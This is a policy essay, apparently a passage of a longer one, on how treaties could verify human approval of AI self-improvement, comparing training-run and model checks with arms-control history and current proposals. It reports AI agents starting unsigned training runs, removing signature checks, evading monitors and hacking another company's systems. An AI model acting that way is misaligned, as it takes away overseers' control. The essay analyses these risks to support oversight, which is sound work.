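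Both figures come from Anthropic, which based the second on Slack messages and other internal records. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Hyperdimensional compares this to a company publishing unaudited accounts. The essay favours private verification bodies that would check whether AI companies do what they claim. It opposes detailed government standards for now because it doubts that officials could write good ones. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Those evaluators could check figures like these.

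Agents also act too often for people to approve each action under a treaty, though people could realistically approve plans, runs and new models. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. At one second per decision, a person would need about 32 years without a break to approve a billion of them. Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of the most serious.

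Anthropic has published an example that resembles the design stage of the worked case. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work by how far it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

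Evidence also suggests that human judgement still improves research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These numbers are rough because another copy of Claude judged the answers. But a manager who examines a plan properly can probably still improve it, and she has little reason to try if the rule requires only her signature.

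### Approving the finished model instead

If the manager waits until B is finished, she can compare its test results with A's and sign a hash of B's actual weights. Before the run, she has only a forecast of B's performance. An official who can't judge a training recipe may find test results much easier to understand.

By then, however, B may already have been in use. OpenAI said its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions. If the company in the example did the same with a checkpoint of B on day 20, B would have helped improve itself 22 days before the run ended and the manager could approve it.

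B could also have done harm before a human approved it. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released to the public. Approval given only before public release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

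The manager would also be under more pressure to say yes, because refusing after the run would waste 42 days of computing on 50,000 chips, rather than the planning time lost by refusing beforehand. The weights would also exist by the end of the run, and somebody could steal them.

A treaty could therefore require one signature to train a model and another to use it for AI research. The second rule would have to cover checkpoints too, or the company could use an unfinished version of B for AI research without the second signature.

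### The same case at both verification points

| Stage | What checks on the training run show | What checks on the model show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A designs the recipe | Nothing yet | Whether A is capable of this work and, if inspectors can read its outputs, that it did it |
| The manager signs | Who signed, before what date, and for which files | Nothing |
| The company trains B | Whether the run matched the plan | How B's abilities compare with A's |
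| B starts designing the next recipe | Nothing until the company submits another plan | What B is working on, if inspectors can read its outputs |

Now suppose the manager never signed and the agent started the run itself. Inspectors who tested only B would get the same results in both cases, but those who checked the training run would find a large job without a signature.

The company might not know about the unsigned run either. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers have tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. These tools have to work even if the agents try to evade them, unless the developer has strong evidence that it can trust the agents. The same requirement applies to the program that checks signatures in step 5, because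 if A maintains the company's software, A might be able to remove the check.

Checks on the training run are much less useful once B starts designing its successor, because B can do this without changing any weights. The signature on B's training plan does not cover what B may do afterwards, so inspectors would have to check B's hash and sample its outputs, as they would for any other model used inside the company. If they checked only training runs, they would hear nothing more about the project until the company submitted a finished recipe.

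Even with every signature in place, it is unclear whether the company has complied. The Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance", and the manager may have assisted only by signing. Conitzer asks whether the process still counts as recursive self-improvement if AI does all the work and humans approve each step. He worries that at some point the humans will stop understanding what is happening and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

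### Improvements that need little or no training

The agent could also improve itself without a large training run, for example by rewriting its system prompt or building a better tool for searching past experiments. The table shows which checks would reveal each kind of improvement.

| Improvement | Compute accounting | Training record | Hash of the weights | Hash of prompts and tools | New capability test |
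| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A better system prompt | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if inspectors use the new prompt |
| A better tool | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the model has the tool |
| More attempts at each task | Perhaps, as extra inference | No | No | No | Yes, if inspectors allow as many attempts |
| A small fine-tuning run | Probably not | Only if the developer declares the run | Yes | No | Yes, if the test covers the new skill |
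| Faster training code | No | Yes, once a declared run uses it | No | No | No |

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on another 300 million tokens would take 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 chips like the H100 could finish in about four hours. Compute accounting is far too imprecise to detect a run this small. The new hash would show that the model had changed, but not who had ordered the change.

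Faster training code is harder to classify because it doesn't make any existing model more capable. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup. If the company in the example used such code to train B, the plan would include the code's hash, and the code's history might show that A wrote it.

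Clymer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. In recursive learning, a model might generate training data, learn from it, and become better at generating more. Each round changes the weights, so inspectors can look for a training run. In recursive software R&D, AI systems improve their algorithms and so become better at improving them. They might do much of this in small experiments that inspectors would not see.

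Small runs also show how little human approval can involve. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, giving it no real detail on how to proceed. The system trained a small model from scratch without further help, then improved it when he asked. The model was much weaker than the system that built it, but his requests were arguably the only human approval in the process.

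An official can't personally review every change of this kind. A treaty could treat a research model's weights, prompts and tools as one package, and require a new signature only when the package gained access to training chips or scored well above the last approved version. Inspectors could use the hashes to find unsigned packages, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the model was given extra attempts at each task.

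### Testing whether the approver understood

Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with 20 experts to recommend four measures, which they describe as a bare minimum. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even once AI agents do most of the work. They should not rely on AI systems to assess evidence about safety without a compelling reason to trust those systems. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and they should protect critical software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves. The paper says that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, but it doesn't explain how an outsider could tell whether a developer's staff understood their own work.

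Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for this purpose in October 2026. They write that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless", and that developers need to maintain comprehension to comply with the Beijing statement. In an audit, outside experts who have worked inside the company for months choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe. They question the people responsible at short notice for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Staff may use AI tools to find files but not to answer questions, and must say if they learned something only after the work was finished.

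For each important part of the design, the software and the research process, at least one person has to show a thorough understanding and be familiar with the results. If they fail, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including release for internal use, until it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

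In the worked case, auditors might ask the manager and her team why the recipe uses more computer code than the last one, what A tried and rejected, and how the run might fail. If only A could answer, the team would fail the audit and the company could not use B. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand models better than the field as a whole does, so the team could pass without explaining why B behaves as it does, and B could still surprise them.

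The number of audits needed follows the same sampling formula as chip inspections. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5 per cent, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to select any particular project. If a company completed 1,000 projects in three months and auditors chose 17 at random, the recipe for B would have a 1.7 per cent chance of selection. Since frontier runs are few, a treaty could instead require an audit for every signed plan above a certain size.

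Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. In public AI projects from 224 organisations, the typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent for code with detectable AI use and by 54 per cent for other code. Better code could explain part of the drop, and private companies may work differently, but the figures suggest that reviewers are struggling to keep up.

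Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier company, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that their grading rules need testing. The method also depends on a culture in which staff can admit ignorance without punishment. That would be hard to maintain under a treaty, because a failed audit could become evidence against a government, giving it a strong reason to coach its engineers. Auditors also can't ask about projects they don't know exist. Bodkin and colleagues expect the need for large amounts of computing to expose most secret projects, but it wouldn't expose small experiments.

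### Would a precise rule miss the point?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and report that 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, however, count only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk in one of the study's charts. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines would help.

Their main doubt was about definitions. One forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. A rule requiring a signature on every run is very concrete, but a company could follow it and still go through an intelligence explosion. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others worried that strict enforcement would require unjustifiable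 surveillance, or that a line drawn too early would block useful work.

The experts who would have to tell the manager what to look for don't agree either. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

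The best argument for a signature rule is that it is simple and trustworthy, which is how one former frontier-company researcher described red lines: "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Two rival governments can agree on whether a manager's signature is valid and whether it came before the run, even if they may never agree on whether she understood the plan.

Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, and more information about the models companies use internally. Signed plans could supply some of this if developers let inspectors read them. Inspectors would learn how many large runs each company had started, which AI systems had helped design them, and how often the responsible official had refused approval.

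## What would states have to reveal to inspectors in each case?

To check a signed training plan, inspectors need the data, code and settings it refers to. A rival developer could use the same files to copy the run. Checks on models have a similar problem, because evidence that a state is complying usually contains other information too.

| Verification point | Check | What inspectors need | What else they could learn |
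| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Chip counts | The number, type and location of chips | How much computing the state could use in a crisis, and where to attack it |
| Training run | Power and network readings | When the chips work, and on what kind of task | The pace of a company's experiments, and its bottlenecks |
| Training run | Replay | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | The training method, and the weights themselves |
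| Model | Tests | The model with its usual tools and instructions | Its abilities, including military ones, and how to make it misbehave |
| Model | Samples of real outputs | Logs of internal work | What researchers, soldiers or spies are using it for |

Chip counts are sensitive because they reveal a state's position in an industrial contest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States and China are competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests that data centres could file confidential hardware inventories, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). She rates this as hard to achieve soon, because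 it needs a central body with the power to demand the inventories.

Of these, a training record is the most valuable to a commercial rival. Inspectors who replay part of a run on their own machines need a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is almost the same as the finished model.

Model tests can expose secrets on both sides. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the next model to answer them. The questions may also show what the inspecting government knows. For example, a hacking test built around an unpublished software flaw would reveal that flaw. Confidential computing can hide the questions, but inspectors still need to test the model with the tools and instructions its users give it, which are secret if the user is an intelligence agency.

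### Why states refuse access that would clear them

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its promise only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

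Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit a cheating state could lose if the deal collapsed. G is how much better off the state is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of an attempt.

Suppose S is 5, G is 20 and k is 1. Inspectors then need at least a 50 per cent chance of exposing an attempt if λ is 0.2, and at least a 73 per cent chance if λ is 0.25. An AI system that sped up research would raise λ, and a decisive lead in AI would raise G, so a ban on self-improvement would need unusually close monitoring.

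The monitoring also must not give the other state so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal. This limits how open a state can be. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this limit, some level of monitoring would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

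The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq therefore obstructed visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding something. If an AI agreement treated refusing an inspection as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues suggest, a government that closed a data centre to protect its spies would look the same as one hiding a training run.

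### Why ordinary uses make control harder

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to tell apart, and the same access reveals more when the technology is widely used.

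| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. States tolerate this because the inspections reveal little about their tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other military secrets. They suggest that states regulate the use of AI instead of its possession, but accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

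That prediction fits models better than large training runs, because people can use the same model to write advertisements or to design its successor. Inspectors can at least tell a large training run from most other computing, and a valid signature would separate an approved run from an unapproved one. The remaining problem is integration, because customers and an intelligence agency may use the same cluster of chips at different times of day.

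States can change how integrated or distinguishable a technology is. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, and talks on a missile freeze failed. Once the Soviets put their missiles in silos, the Americans could tell them apart from space rockets and stopped demanding inspections. Governments could similarly keep frontier training away from military computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices.

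### Two missiles with the same first stage

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

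According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators succeeded by limiting inspectors' access. The United States asked for intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. The neutron readings that Help Net Security described served the same purpose. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

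Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, having concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman also discusses domestic politics in a later book, which argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

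The comparison with AI fails because inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with a single physical measurement, and every missile left through a gate. Inspectors have no such measurement for a model, and a developer can send a model out over a cable or run it in the building where it was trained. A signature check on each training job is the nearest equivalent to the sensor, since it gives a yes-or-no answer and reveals nothing about the training method. But it covers only the chips on which inspectors have installed it.

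### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a nuclear test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections, and 14 per cent with seven. They could do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but negotiators could not work out from seismology alone which number was enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of a full ban also argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion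 in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but opponents could choose the assumptions about geology and construction that made it look easiest.

The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Negotiators on AI might make a similar compromise by covering large training runs and leaving out small experiments and the private use of models.

Comparing AI verification to nuclear test bans makes it look easier than it is. The shock from an underground explosion crosses borders, so each side had some evidence before it asked for an inspection. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Unlike explosions of a given size, training runs that produce a given ability also become harder to detect, because they need less computation every year.

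Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Technical work can still start before governments agree. For example, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the monitoring system for a full nuclear test ban. Daley recommends joint tests of AI monitoring too, but in much shorter cycles.

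### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. This is partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley notes that the talks on inspections also broke down over commercial confidentiality, research on biological defence, and export controls.

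This comparison is too pessimistic for large training runs, because tens of thousands of chips need a power supply and a supply chain that outsiders can monitor. It fits small fine-tuning runs and finished models better, since they need far less equipment. But inspecting these may still reveal less than inspecting a vaccine plant, because a sealed computer may be able to test a model without showing anyone the weights, whereas an inspector who takes a sample from the plant takes away the manufacturer's microbes.

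### Who does the inspecting?

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

- Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time in treaties among many states, compared with 4.9 per cent in two-party treaties.
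- Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of national inspectors.
- All ten clauses that forbade interference with a state's satellites and other surveillance were in two-party treaties. So were all seven bans on concealment.

They therefore recommend a new international organisation for AI, which would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Such an organisation could also ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could see everything and report only whether a state had complied, as long as both sides trusted it. States might not trust it, because the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

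The data cover only treaties that states concluded, so they can't show what would have rescued the negotiations that failed, and a common arrangement is not necessarily an effective one. Staffing AI inspections would also be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector who left for one of those companies would bring knowledge of its competitors.

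### Can better monitoring keep more secrets?

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that improving one part of verification can make another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state fear espionage more.

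Better analysis doesn't necessarily break the cycle. A program that can find a hidden training run in power readings can also combine those readings with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to work out when a company will finish its next model. The other side can store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. A more capable monitor could therefore leave fewer deals that both sides would accept. Daley bases this claim on the history of nuclear verification, since there is no AI agreement to test it on.

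Harack and colleagues make the opposing case, proposing simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a special data centre that both sides have checked. Programs in the special centre would process secret data without exposing it. If they released only an agreed answer, such as whether a run had broken a rule, inspectors could learn that a state was complying and little else. Their report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. It concludes that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

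The INF sensor is a precedent for this approach. Daley wants something similar, which he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole system facing a hostile state.

Even yes-or-no answers leak information if there are enough of them. If 100 data centres each reported every hour whether they were training a model, the 876,000 answers in a year would show when and where the country trained models. A single monthly answer for all the sites, saying only whether an unsigned run had taken place, would reveal almost nothing as long as the answer was no. But inspectors could then learn of an unsigned run a month late, and after a yes they would have to ask for the details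 that the system was designed to hide.

Narrow answers are more useful for verifying training runs than for verifying models. A yes or no is enough when inspectors ask whether every large job had a valid signature or whether a run stayed under the limit. They can also ask whether a model scored below a threshold, but a system that released only the score would hide unexpected behavior, such as the unsanctioned attacks that AISI came across during a routine evaluation.

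### How soon would the alarm come?

If inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have what Daley calls "information, not a warning". The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which a company trains model B for 42 days.

| Check | Earliest likely alarm | What the company could have done by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check on each job | Before the run | Nothing, if the check works |
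| Power sensors | Minutes to a day | Trained for a day |
| Weight snapshots | The next inspection of the chips | Trained for days or weeks |
| Replay of the training record | During the run if the company hands over records as it goes, otherwise after day 42 | Finished B |
| Full test of B | Days or weeks after inspectors receive B | Used B to design its successor |
| Yearly review | Up to a year | Completed eight such runs in a row |

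According to Krawec, the IAEA reaches its conclusions about a country once a year, as in the last row, although its inspectors and cameras work all year. Panda describes the agency's core task as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material, in quantities large enough to matter for a weapon. A yearly conclusion would rarely be timely for AI, because a 42-day training run would have about a 12 per cent chance of still being under way when the conclusion arrived.

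Inspectors would also have little time after the run ended. If B had 400 billion parameters, a 10-gigabit connection could copy its weights in about 11 minutes, and B could start research the same day. For declared models, a treaty could require a waiting period at least as long as the test. Anthropic's promised 14-day delay would allow a short test but not a month of elicitation.

Checks on the model may detect small violations sooner than checks on training runs. A daily hash of the model in use would reveal the four-hour fine-tuning run from the previous section within a day, if the company used the new version where inspectors could see it.

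Governments then have to act on the alarm. If a power sensor detected an undeclared run on its second day, they would have 40 days to agree on access, which can be difficult, as the argument over three or seven inspections shows. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Daley also proposes that the parties agree on the consequences in advance, starting with closer inspection and escalating to loss of access to each other's markets.

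## Which of the two do current proposals and laws check?

As of December 2026, no international agreement provides for checks on either training runs or models. The most detailed draft agreement would limit training runs. The EU AI Act, which is already law, uses the size of a training run to select models that officials may then test. In the United States, AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators and auditors, who could examine both training runs and models.

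*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from researchers at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who checks, and with what access | What they check | Would they notice unapproved self-improvement? |
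| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | A run above 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-class chips in one place | Coalition inspectors, at first with physical access to the chips | The training run | A large run, yes. A small one, probably not |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission or its experts, through an interface or the source code | The model | The ability, but not the act |
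| Embedded evaluators | None, since they are there all the time | Outsiders with access similar to an employee's | Both | Quite possibly, if they look at the right project |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal teams, a hired auditor and an independent committee | The company's internal controls | Only if the controls cover it |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft bans any training run above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Model B in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 72 times the Strict Threshold, so it would be illegal even with a manager's approval. The draft is therefore much stricter than the self-improvement red line, which allows a run of any size if humans approve it and take part. The draft would also have blocked some fairly ordinary models. Scher and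 colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors at monitored sites would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would initially need continuing physical access. Once tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips were ready, the coalition could inspect less often and permit more uses. The United States and China could also independently verify each other's compliance instead of relying on each other's word.

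The 16-chip allowance could let a training run pass the approval threshold with no inspector on site, because 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can do 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. The same chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Five sets of 16 chips could do it in one year if their owner could link them without losing efficiency.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for relying on training limits. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so they prefer a cautious limit set in advance. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which makes it practical to monitor. Their most important reason is that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspections.

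This last reason may no longer hold. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, nine months after the draft appeared. Whether that counts as substantial automation is debatable. If it does, the draft's reasoning implies that limiting training is no longer enough. The coalition would also have to control what existing models do, even though the draft is meant to preserve access to current AI.

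The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models without crossing the thresholds. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as gradual gains. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress, and a similar jump might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computing that it never reaches the thresholds. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would help to enforce the restrictions, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

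One of the research checks suits a self-improvement ban particularly well. In runs between the two thresholds, developers could use only approved methods, such as those on a published list, and inspectors would treat any new method as evidence of banned research. They would not have to find out whether a person or an AI system had invented it, which they can't determine from weights and chip logs. But the check applies only to runs that inspectors monitor. The four-hour fine-tuning run in the earlier example used 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the Monitored Threshold, so nobody would have to approve it unless inspectors counted it together with the model's original training.

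Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, putting secrets at risk and imposing costs on industry. They also address the objection that centralising computing and tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. This reply will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the surveillance as a harm with little benefit to justify it.

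Other critics could call the draft too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence, so a state that withdrew could quickly start a forbidden run. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting another country's project.

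### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward that total, as well as pretraining. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by shifting compute to later stages of training.

The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model reaches the threshold or after learning that it will. Model B would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day of its 42-day run, and the company would have known this when it planned the run. So the Commission could hear about B well before training ended.

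A model that crosses the threshold is still legal, but its developer has to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, which lets it cover efficient or distilled models.

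Article 92 then allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

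This two-step design matters for a treaty because it puts into law the limited role for compute described earlier, in which the size of a run only helps decide which models get tested. A slightly wrong threshold therefore does less harm under the Act than under MIRI's draft, where it would ban a harmless run or permit a dangerous one.

However, the first step depends largely on the developer's honesty. The Act does not provide for chip counts or power sensors, so a company that trained a model secretly might go unnoticed. Relying on honesty may be acceptable for companies that want to sell in Europe and fear the fines, but rival governments would have to add the checks on computing described earlier.

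The Act also covers only part of what a self-improvement ban would cover. Recital 110 lists models training other models as a possible systemic risk, so the Commission has grounds to test a model's research ability. But no article requires a human to approve a training run. If an AI agent started the run for model B by itself, the company would have the same duty to report B's size as if a manager had approved it.

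Internal use is an even larger problem. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer places on the market. Recital 97 leaves out models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, as long as they don't affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. If a company kept B entirely for its own AI research, which is the use the red line is about, the Commission's right to test it would at best be open to dispute.

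### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would avoid this problem. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, and that Amodei had written a second essay, which set out a five-part plan for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Both companies have therefore moved beyond a general promise, but it is much less clear how much their evaluators will be able to see.

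An evaluator with access like an employee's could read staff messages about a run, look up who wrote the code, and use internal models long before their release. In the example, the evaluator might notice that model A had started a job nobody had signed off on. She might also notice something no sensor could detect, such as a manager who approved plans without opening them.

She would still see only a small part of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any time in August, so a few evaluators would have to rely on samples and on the company's own monitoring. They would also be there at the company's invitation, and without a law or contract that protects their access, the company could presumably ask them to leave.

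Under a treaty, the main objection would be espionage. China has no reason to trust evaluators whom Anthropic selected, and the United States would be unlikely to allow Chinese officials to read Anthropic's messages. The inspectors who lived at Votkinsk watched the factory gate but not the design office. Each country could instead embed its own evaluators and let foreign inspectors check that the national system works. This would fit the IDAIS scientists' idea that developers should first satisfy their domestic authorities. However, a government that wanted to cheat would then control the people closest to the evidence.

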